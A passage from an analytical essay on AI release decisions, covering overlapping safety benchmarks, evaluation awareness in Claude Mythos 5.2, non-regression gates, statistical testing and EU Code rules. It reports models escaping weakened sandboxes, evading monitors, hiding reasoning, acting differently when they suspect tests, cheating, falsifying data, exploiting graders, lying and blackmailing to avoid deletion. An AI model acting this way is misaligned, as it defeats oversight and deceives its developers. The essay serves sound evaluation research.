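Overlapping tests cause a different problem, because they tend to move together. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tests 24 language models on five benchmarks. Three of these, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and a set of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, mainly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. XSTest mostly tests for over-refusal, and BBQ for social bias. Anyone who averaged the five equally would give refusal of harmful requests 60% of the weight, without having decided that it matters three times as much as bias.

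Counting similar tests separately can reverse a release decision. Suppose a candidate improves by 2 points on each of four jailbreak tests and gets worse by 5 points on a test of false reports. The average of the five results improves by 0.6 points. If the developer first averages the four jailbreak results into one, the overall average gets worse by 1.5 points. Points on different tests aren't equivalent anyway, but here the sign changes only because there are more jailbreak tests.

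Correlations give a rough measure of the overlap. If *k* tests vary equally and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as stable as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) uncorrelated tests. For five tests with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Five improvements are then not much more evidence of a broad gain in safety than one. (Uncorrelated scores aren't automatically safe to add up, because the value of improving one metric may still depend on the level of another.)

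*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined how far safety benchmarks overlap with general capability. The researchers collected many language models' results on standard capability benchmarks, used principal component analysis to reduce them to one capability score per model, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, but some didn't. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

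Those models are now obsolete, and the correlations may have changed. More recent evidence is piecemeal, but it also points in both directions. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. This fits a positive link between capability and alignment, although the larger models may also have had better safety training. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening in newer models. Artificial Analysis now plots its safety index against a measure of general intelligence, so readers can look for a link themselves.

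A safety gain that correlates with capability is still real. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicine, patients benefit whatever the reason. But it is a mistake for a developer to count the same gain twice, as better safety and as greater usefulness, and use both to outweigh a regression on something else. The gain is also weak evidence that the developer's safety work is succeeding.

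A developer still needs more than one test when results are highly correlated, because correlations describe past models and the candidate may break the pattern. Sonnet 5 became more robust to misuse in general, but slightly more vulnerable to two methods: harmful instructions in the system prompt, and "prefill" attacks, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about tracking and surveillance. A developer can group related tests so that their number doesn't decide the outcome, and still check each group for any result that moves in the opposite direction from the rest.

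### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

Some metrics show how good the evidence from other metrics is. Evaluation awareness is the clearest example, and it matters a lot for interpreting the results of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

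Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's output, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

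AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and described its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on those findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. A model can consider this without acting on it, just as an employee may wonder whether a suspicious email is a phishing drill and handle it the same way regardless. The 43% and the 96% therefore measure different things, and they also come from different tests.

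A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters because the developer wants to use the 3.1% to predict what the model will do in real use, and the prediction is worse if the model behaves differently in tests. Drug regulators have a related problem with surrogate measures, such as a blood test that stands in for survival. The suspicion itself doesn't hurt anyone, so it would be a mistake to weigh awareness as one more harm against the fall in sandbox violations. Doing so would also reward a developer for training the model to stop voicing its suspicions, which could improve the awareness score while making the evidence worse.

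Awareness may be dangerous in itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that some forms of situational awareness are undesirable and create risks, and a model that meant to deceive its developers would benefit from knowing when they were testing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, so a developer who counts awareness as a risk still has to decide how far to believe the other results.

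If we assume, pessimistically, that Mythos 5.2 never breaks out of the sandbox when awareness shapes its behaviour, then all the violations come from the other runs. If awareness shaped 43% of runs, the violation rate in the rest would be 3.1% divided by 0.57, or 5.4%. If it shaped about 92%, the rate in the rest would equal that of Mythos 5. If it shaped 96%, the rate in the rest would be 78%, twice that of Mythos 5.

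The 43% suits this calculation better, because Anthropic meant it to count cases where awareness affected a choice. With that figure, most of the improvement over Mythos 5 remains. But it comes from Anthropic's audit rather than the sandbox test, and the scenarios a model recognises as tests may also be the most tempting ones. The most useful figure would be the share of sandbox runs in which awareness made a difference.

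Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but showed less awareness in the audit. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the extra awareness of Mythos 5.2 didn't improve its score much. But even the lower awareness of Opus 5.5 may have improved its score.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The main objection to discounting good results when test awareness is high is that a model can know it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. If it does, a high awareness rate is no reason to doubt the results. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that its system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, in either direction.

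Experiments support part of this objection. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose to them shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

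Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a similar pattern in Gemini. The researchers used three sets of artificial scenarios, including one in which the model can avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. When Gemini clearly reasoned that the scenario was contrived, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It did so less often when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was a puzzle or a role-play. In one run it falsified data after calling the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". These are associations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that the model's beliefs caused its behaviour.

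Some causal evidence on Anthropic's newest model is less comforting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, by giving it an obvious chance to cheat. Adding the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

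This is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen, because the sentence told Fable that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to naming its objective. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the main comparison used one environment. But other observations in the same post fit the result. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If that is right, the model mainly became better at avoiding recognisable traps.

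The sentence reduced cheating by a factor of almost five. If awareness reduced sandbox violations by the same factor, the 3.1% rate would be about 15% without it. That is far worse than the published figure but still less than half of Mythos 5's 39%. This estimate is rough, because the factor may not carry over from one test to another, and the 39% may need a correction too.

Researchers can also suppress awareness by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity directly. Longterm Wiki summarises such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Google DeepMind cautions that the side effects of steering can themselves cause bad behaviour. Such an experiment is still useful when a model has a perfect score, because any misbehaviour it reveals is worth investigating.

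Sometimes the awareness figures are too small to fully explain an improvement. Longterm Wiki also reports that training against scheming cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If these figures describe the same tests, the awareness o3 expressed could account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, even if every aware run would otherwise have included a covert action. Unexpressed awareness could account for more.

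### How to apply the discount

A developer should therefore base the discount on the measured effect of awareness rather than on how often it occurs. To measure that effect, it can run the same scenarios with and without a cue that reveals the purpose of the test. If the results barely change, a high awareness rate isn't much of a problem. If they change a lot, the developer can replace the single score with a range and check whether both ends lead to the same decision under its rule. For the sandbox test, every value in a range of 3.1% to 15% would favour Mythos 5.2 over Mythos 5, but under an absolute limit of 10%, the two ends would lead to different decisions.

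The discount has to apply to regressions as well as improvements. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in real use, so some regressions may be misleading. OpenAI makes this kind of argument when it says that its GPT-6 models bypassed access restrictions because they often mistook the exercise for a prompt-injection test. Even if that explanation is right, a model that breaks rules when a situation resembles a puzzle may meet such situations in real use.

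Another approach is to use tests that the model can't easily distinguish from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that models show signs of knowing they are being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. Where rates of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than tests with difficult prompts in 4 of 4. But a simulation of ordinary use will hardly ever include very rare events, such as a tempting chance to leave the sandbox that an agent gets once in a million tasks. OpenAI's current approach, set out in *How we measure alignment* (2026), combines simulation with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

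Awareness of being tested is hard to measure if models stop writing down what they think. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. It also says that in an AISI experiment, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A fall in voiced awareness could therefore mean that a model suspects tests less often, or that it has stopped saying so.

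Unlike evaluation awareness, monitorability also protects people after release, when a monitor may stop an agent before it does damage. A decline in monitorability makes the test results less reliable and the deployed model more dangerous, so a developer should give the other results less weight and also count the decline itself as a loss of safety.

The size of that loss can depend on another metric. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that escaped unnoticed in 14% of its attempts would have done so almost as often overall if it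 never refused.

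## Non-regression gates: no protected metric may get worse

Even when a developer knows what its metrics measure and how far to trust them, it still needs a rule for release decisions. One of the simplest is a *non-regression gate*, which blocks any candidate that has become noticeably worse on an important metric.

The developer first lists the metrics it wants to protect. It then gives each one a *margin*, the largest worsening it will tolerate. If *I* and *C* are the failure rates of the incumbent and the candidate, and *m* is the margin, the candidate passes only if

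*C*ᵢ − *I*ᵢ ≤ *m*ᵢ for every protected metric *i*.

If the developer in the invented example protects all four metrics and sets each margin at 0.2 percentage points, the candidate fails on two, because false reports rose by 0.6 points and self-harm violations by 0.3. With margins of 0.5 points, it would fail only on false reports. Its large improvements on jailbreaks and prompt injections don't change either result, and larger ones wouldn't either.

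If the developer protects every metric and sets every margin at zero, a model can pass only if it dominates the incumbent or ties with it. With margins of 0.2 points, a candidate could get 0.1 points worse on all four metrics and still pass. Zhang and colleagues note that an approved model can therefore be worse on average, and suggest adding the average as another protected metric if that matters.

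A gate can also work on individual cases instead of rates. *AgentDevel* (Di Zhang, 2026) describes a release process for AI agents that treats tasks the old version passed and the new version fails as the most alarming evidence against a release. Rates can hide such changes. If the old version mishandled five conversations about self-harm and the new version mishandled five different ones, the rate would be the same, but five people would now get a bad reply where they used to get a good one. A strict ban on such changes wouldn't work for most language models, though, because their answers vary between attempts, and even the old version would fail some cases that it passed the day before.

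### Precedents in railways, medicine and music streaming

French transport law has a principle called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists it among the ways to judge whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough for the road. French regulations now use a near-synonym, GAME, which replaces *aussi bon* with *équivalent*. A 2003 decree introduced it for metros, trams and similar systems. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a 2012 decree requiring that any change to the national railways leave the network's overall safety at least equivalent to its previous level.

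The word "overall" makes GAME more flexible than a pure gate. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state body that oversees guided transport safety, allows a gain in one part of a system's structure to offset a weakness in another if the operator can justify it. But it doesn't allow a lower risk of individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, to offset a higher risk of collective ones, such as derailments and fires. STRMTG reasons that collective accidents are more severe and that the public is more averse to them. An AI developer could similarly let small changes in harassment and hateful language offset each other, but let nothing offset a regression on weapons.

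Medicine has a stricter version, the non-inferiority trial, in which researchers must show that a new drug isn't worse than an established one by more than a margin they set beforehand. If the trial is too small to settle the question, the drug fails. Researchers often use this design when the new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects, or when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo.

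Technology companies have adopted the same test for changes to their products. They run A/B tests and use *guardrail metrics*, which they don't expect a change to improve but don't want it to damage. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule used at Spotify. The company ships a change if and only if:

- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
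- every guardrail metric has passed a non-inferiority test;
- no metric shows a significant deterioration;
- no check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

In the example, the company wants people to play more music. Minutes of music played is the success metric, and minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail, in case people merely switch from podcasts to music. The share of users whose app crashes is in the third group. The quality check tests whether the experiment split users between the two versions in the intended proportions.

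The first condition matters because a candidate identical to the incumbent would satisfy the other three, even though there would be no reason to release it. In practice, the guardrails stop many changes. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail regressions.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The European Union has a related comparison in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models and their *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for one of these risks if it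 compares well with a *safe reference model*. It has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- On every relevant benchmark of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
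- The developer knows of no other difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

Scores must be "no higher" because these benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a model that knows more about growing viruses could give an attacker more help. Failure rates like those in the example fall under the third condition. A candidate that knew no more biology than the reference model but was much easier to jailbreak would meet the second condition and probably fail the third.

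Developers release new flagship models largely because they are more capable, so most won't qualify. The status is better suited to minor updates and to smaller, cheaper models.

A model with this status gets less scrutiny for the risk in question. The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report otherwise due to the EU's AI Office every six months. The developer still has to justify the status in its original report. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the developer runs lighter evaluations for risks where a model qualifies and full assessments for all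 others.

Appendix 2.2 therefore sets the level of scrutiny but doesn't forbid any release. A developer whose model scores higher than the reference must do the full evaluation, but can still release the model if it finds the risks acceptable under separate criteria.

A model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without completing the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model must complete the assessment first. If a reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

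### The case for a gate

The four kinds of failure in the example mostly harm different people. Someone in a suicidal crisis gains little from a model that is better at ignoring malicious emails, so it is hard to justify the upgrade to that person by pointing to the average. A gate protects each group separately by blocking any upgrade that makes the failure rate that matters to that group much worse, even if the upgrade helps others.

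With a gate, the developer also doesn't have to decide how many false reports are as bad as one successful weapons jailbreak. People who disagree strongly about that ratio may still agree that neither rate should rise by more than a small amount. Setting the margins still involves judgement, since a developer that allows a rise of 0.2 points on self-harm and 1.0 on false reports has treated them differently. But it is easier to decide how much worse one harm may get than to decide how much of it is as bad as a given amount of another.

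A gate is also less sensitive to how the developer splits its tests than a rule that counts improvements. Splitting the weapons test into two that both improve doesn't change the gate's result. But splitting a metric that got worse can change it. If all of the increase in self-harm violations came from conversations about one method, which made up a fifth of the test, the rate on that fifth would have risen by 1.5 points instead of 0.3. Testing that method separately would make the gate stricter, but arguably for a good reason.

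The argument about fairness between groups is incomplete, because a gate protects each group from being made worse off by an upgrade but not from missing out on one. Holding back the candidate keeps the incumbent running, so hidden instructions succeed 4.0% of the time instead of 1.5%. Protecting people at risk of self-harm therefore leaves other people exposed to more successful attacks. The gate is easiest to defend if a developer is more responsible for harms it introduces than for harms it fails to remove, and harder to defend if only total harm counts.

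### Bad incumbents and small losses

Even people who accept that distinction may object that the gate takes the incumbent as its standard, however bad the incumbent is.

Railway regulators deal with this by restricting what can serve as the standard. Under the EU rules quoted in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), a reference system must be "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". A human train driver can count as one. In France, the reference needs a good operating record and the approval of state inspectors. STRMTG also requires the comparison to account for improvements in standards and experience gained since the older system was built, so a new tram line that is only as safe as one designed decades ago may not be safe enough.

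This reply works, but it relies on someone having judged the reference acceptable on other grounds. The gate preserves that level of safety but couldn't have established it. An AI developer that wants to give the same reply needs an absolute limit as well as a gate.

Sometimes no earlier model is a suitable baseline. The first model that can make purchases from a user's accounts has no predecessor whose record of unauthorised purchases can be compared with its own, and an older model may have a perfect score only because it couldn't do the task. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which applies the principle to automated road transport, cites a provision that lets the operator establish the level of safety through a dedicated safety study if no comparable system exists.

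Another objection is that a gate can block a large gain because of a trivial loss. Suppose a candidate eliminated weapons-related jailbreaks but was 0.21 points worse on harassment, and the gate allowed a decline of at most 0.20. The gate would block the candidate, which seems absurd if the developer has no quick way to fix the harassment problem.

The French rules accept a loss of this kind. A new tram line may save lives by taking people out of their cars, since trams are generally safer than cars. But STRMTG doesn't let operators count that benefit, because it thinks counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. This seems right for keeping trams safe, but it could also block a slightly less safe tram line that would have prevented many road deaths. An AI developer faces a similar choice if users who can't get its new model would turn to a competitor's more dangerous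 one.

The best reply is to choose the protected metrics and margins carefully. A developer that protects 50 metrics with tiny margins will often block good models over losses that hardly matter. If it protects only the metrics where a loss would be serious, and sets each margin at the point where it would object, then a loss that exceeds a margin is by definition not trivial. Before blocking a model, the developer should also check whether changing a setting would remove the loss, as with candidate B's over-refusal in the earlier example.

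That doesn't fully answer the objection, because wherever the margin is set, some candidates just beyond it will have very large benefits. The case for the gate is strongest when the developer can repair the candidate within weeks, since blocking it then only delays the benefits.

### Drift across releases

Margins create a problem when a developer releases many models in a row. Suppose self-harm violations start at 0.5%, the margin is 0.2 percentage points, and each release raises the rate by the full margin. After ten releases the rate is 2.5%, five times where it started, even though every model passed the gate.

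If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, a series of slightly worse drugs can end with one that is hardly better than a placebo. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*. Spotify similarly warns that one of its teams might not notice a 0.2% decline in a metric nobody is watching, but that many such declines add up.

Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference model, or capping the total worsening across all releases. If the original model were the reference, the tenth release could have a self-harm rate of at most 0.7%. If the cap were 0.4 points a year and one release used half of it, the remaining releases that year would have to share the other 0.2 points.

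A fixed reference, however, doesn't protect later improvements. If the third release cut the rate to 0.1%, the fourth could raise it to 0.7% and still pass, though users would see seven times as many violations. The developer can prevent this by requiring each candidate to pass against both the fixed reference and the incumbent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant would have passed a gate on the tests of difficult conversations if the gate used the August version of GPT-5 Instant as a fixed reference, but failed if it used the October incumbent. This assumes zero margins and no allowance for chance.

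The developer could instead compare each candidate with the best result so far on each metric, so that the standard can only get tighter. But the best measured result is usually partly luck. If a developer tests ten equally safe models and the test has some random error, the lowest of the ten failure rates will be below the true rate, and the next model will have to match that artificially low rate. Retesting the model with the lowest rate on fresh prompts would largely fix this.

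Any of these policies requires the developer to keep the old model and rerun it whenever the test changes, because the old figures may no longer be comparable, as with OpenAI's harassment forecasts.

### Three ways to allow for chance

So far the gate has used true failure rates, but a developer only has estimates. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three easily confused rules that can lead to opposite decisions on the same data, as the self-harm results show.

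With 1,000 prompts per model, the incumbent has five violations and the candidate has eight. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.36, and the margin is 0.2 points. At a one-sided error rate of 5%, the developer allows for chance by adding or subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or 0.59 points.

| Rule | Release if this is at most 0.2 | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
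| Point estimate | Observed worsening | 0.3 | Hold |
| No detected harm | Observed worsening minus 0.59 | −0.29 | Release |
| Non-inferiority | Observed worsening plus 0.59 | 0.89 | Hold |

The difference is less than one standard error, so it isn't a detectable regression. But the data are compatible with a worsening of nearly 0.9 points, more than four times the margin, so the candidate fails the non-inferiority test. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it is here, the "no detected harm" rule releases the model and the non-inferiority rule holds it back.

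The rules differ most when the evidence is poor. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true loss is 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. This model passes the "no detected harm" rule about 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time. A noisier test makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder, so only the non-inferiority rule gives the developer a reason to test more.

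Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains that guardrails checked only for significant deterioration don't increase the sample size an experiment needs. This is partly why the "no detected harm" rule is popular. The rule is convenient for a music app, where the company can undo a bad change and may learn of it quickly from other signals, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model is no more dangerous than the last one.

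Zhang and colleagues also simulated a release decision with many metrics, represented by 32 "slices" of the test data with 512 observations each. The candidate had improved on 31 slices but had lost 0.022 on the other, more than the tolerance of 0.020, so releasing it was an error. Over 20,000 trials, the candidate passed the "no detected harm" rule 99.7% of the time, the non-inferiority rule 2.6% of the time, and the point-estimate rule about 41% of the time.

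The 99.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because the loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, which no test could easily detect. But with the same amount of data, the rule would also pass a loss of about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance, roughly half the time.

### Why more metrics don't require a correction

Statisticians usually apply a correction when they run many tests at once, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests 20 independent metrics, none of which has changed, for any worsening, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If any alarm blocks the release, the developer will hold back most candidates that are no worse than the incumbent.

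The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. This keeps false alarms rare, but each test then needs stronger evidence to detect harm. That is why the "no detected harm" rule did worse in the simulation when there were more metrics, releasing the harmful candidate 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% with 32.

A non-inferiority gate doesn't need this correction. If a candidate is unacceptable, at least one metric has worsened by more than its margin. The candidate must pass the test on that metric to be released, and its chance of passing is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass other tests too can only lower its chance of release. The metrics don't have to be independent, which is useful because safety metrics often overlap. Schultzberg and colleagues prove the same result for guardrails and contrast it with success metrics, where one significant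 improvement is enough. Success metrics need a correction because each extra metric adds another chance to succeed by luck.

Requiring every guardrail to pass makes good candidates fail more often. If each guardrail test has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged metric and the tests are independent, all five pass 33% of the time. For ten guardrails, Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* gives a figure of about 11%. The developer can fix this by making each test more powerful. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, the developer can divide the 20% chance of failure equally among them and design each test to pass an unchanged metric 98% of the time. That takes about 2.2 times as many prompts per metric.

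### How much testing a gate needs

With 1,000 prompts per model, the self-harm gate in the example is almost impossible to pass. If the candidate had exactly five violations, like the incumbent, it would still fail, because the uncertainty alone is about 0.5 points. It would need two violations or fewer. A candidate whose true rate was still 0.5% would pass only about 16% of the time. (These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts.)

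For an 80% chance of passing a truly unchanged candidate, the number of prompts per model is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the failure rate and *m* the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With *p* = 0.005 and *m* = 0.002, this is about 15,400 prompts for each model. If the developer has 20 metrics like this one and wants an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs about 39,000 prompts per metric for each model, or nearly 1.6 million replies in total. Automated grading may make that affordable, but expert review of every reply would not be.

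Even a margin of 0.2 points lets a rate of 0.5% rise by 40%. Limiting the rise to 10% would require a margin of 0.05 points. Because the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, that would take 16 times as many prompts, about 246,000 per model.

Developers can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the differences prompt by prompt. If the models tend to fail on the same conversations, much of the random variation cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 between their failures would halve the required number to about 7,700.

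Harder prompts help even more. On a test where 18% of answers fail, like OpenAI's deliberately difficult harassment prompts for GPT-5.5, a developer could rule out a 10% relative increase with about 5,600 prompts per model. A gate only requires a comparison between the candidate and the incumbent, so it can use difficult prompts even though they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. For rare failures, they may be the only practical choice, provided that a model that does worse on hard cases also tends to do worse on ordinary ones.

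There is little evidence that such gates are practical for language models. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit and a tolerance of 0.03. The procedure rejected every proposed update and kept the existing model, even in a second set of runs where further training had raised average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that developers could certify a language model with a realistic amount of testing.

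A weak test also makes a pass less informative. The 5% error rate is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes, not the chance that a passing candidate is unacceptable. Suppose half of a developer's candidates are unchanged on self-harm and half are just over 0.2 points worse. With 1,000 prompts, about 16% of the first group and 5% of the second will pass, so roughly a quarter of the candidates that pass will be unacceptable. With 15,400 prompts, that share falls to about 6%.

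### Testing until something passes

The gate needs a correction for the number of candidates, though not for the number of metrics. Developers typically produce many versions of a model before release. If they run all of them through the gate and release any that passes, it becomes more likely that at least one bad version will pass by chance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When they applied the usual 5% test to each and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can avoid the correction by using separate development data to choose one candidate, then testing only that one on fresh prompts.

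The same problem arises when a developer repairs a model that failed. If the developer uses the failed prompts to guide the repair and then runs the same prompts again, the new score will partly reflect how well the repair fits those prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired model as a new attempt that needs new data, unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start. Each attempt also adds to the total risk of error. If a developer tests ten unacceptable candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer would have to divide that 5% among all the attempts, so every test would need to be even larger.

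## Absolute limits on each risk

A non-regression gate takes the incumbent's safety record as given, so it can't stop a developer from replacing one dangerous model with another. An *absolute limit* can. The developer sets a ceiling for each risk, and no released model may exceed it, whatever its predecessor did. If *C*ᵢ is the candidate's failure rate on metric *i* and *L*ᵢ is the limit, the candidate passes only if

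*C*ᵢ ≤ *L*ᵢ for every limited metric *i*.

The rule doesn't use the incumbent's results. Gains on other risks don't offset a breach, so a model that exceeds one limit fails even if it is far below all the others.

Suppose the developer in the invented example sets limits of 2%, 5%, 2% and 1%.

| Metric | Limit | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks that succeed | 2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
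| Prompt injections that succeed | 5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| False reports by the model of its own actions | 2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Self-harm policy violations | 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The candidate passes all four, despite the two regressions that would have blocked it under a gate with margins of 0.2 points.

The two rules can also disagree when a candidate dominates the incumbent but breaches a limit. Suppose the incumbent's jailbreak rate had been 4.0%, and a new candidate cut it to 2.5% while improving on the other three metrics. The candidate would still breach the 2% limit. Blocking a candidate over a limit that the incumbent also breaches makes sense only if the developer applies that limit to the incumbent too.

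A limit requires different evidence from a gate. The developer tests only one model, and needs fairly few prompts if that model is well below the limit. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that self-harm violations are under 1%, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit. It needs about 2,000 prompts if the true rate is 0.5% and about 14,000 if the true rate is 0.8%.

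Choosing the prompts is harder. A gate can use unusually difficult prompts, but a fixed limit has to be set for the particular prompts in the test. A 1% limit on harassment would have blocked GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hard prompts, where about 18% of its answers failed, but the model would have easily met the same limit on the estimate for ordinary use. Grading errors also matter more with a fixed limit. If a grader misses the same share of failures in both models, the comparison between them may still be roughly right, but each model will look safer relative to its limit than it is.

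### Each risk and the overall risk

The EU Code of Practice contains a rule of this kind. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines tiers for each systemic risk and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but they may also account for its tendencies or for estimated risk. At least one must be a tier that the current model has not reached. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that explain textbook biology, and a higher one models that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

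Developers can still release a model that reaches a higher tier if they judge the risk acceptable with that tier's required safeguards, which they describe in advance. The Code contains no numerical limits, so developers have to propose and justify their own.

Absolute limits must also include a *safety margin*, which is the distance the developer keeps from the limit. This is different from the margin in a non-regression gate. It has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and attackers who get around the safeguards. For example, if a developer's past tests had missed up to a quarter of failures, it might require a measured rate of no more than 1.5% to meet a 2% limit.

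Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Neither measure mentions the model's benefits.

The developer has to judge both the individual risks and the overall risk. The overall risk might be unacceptable even if each individual one is acceptable, for at least three reasons.

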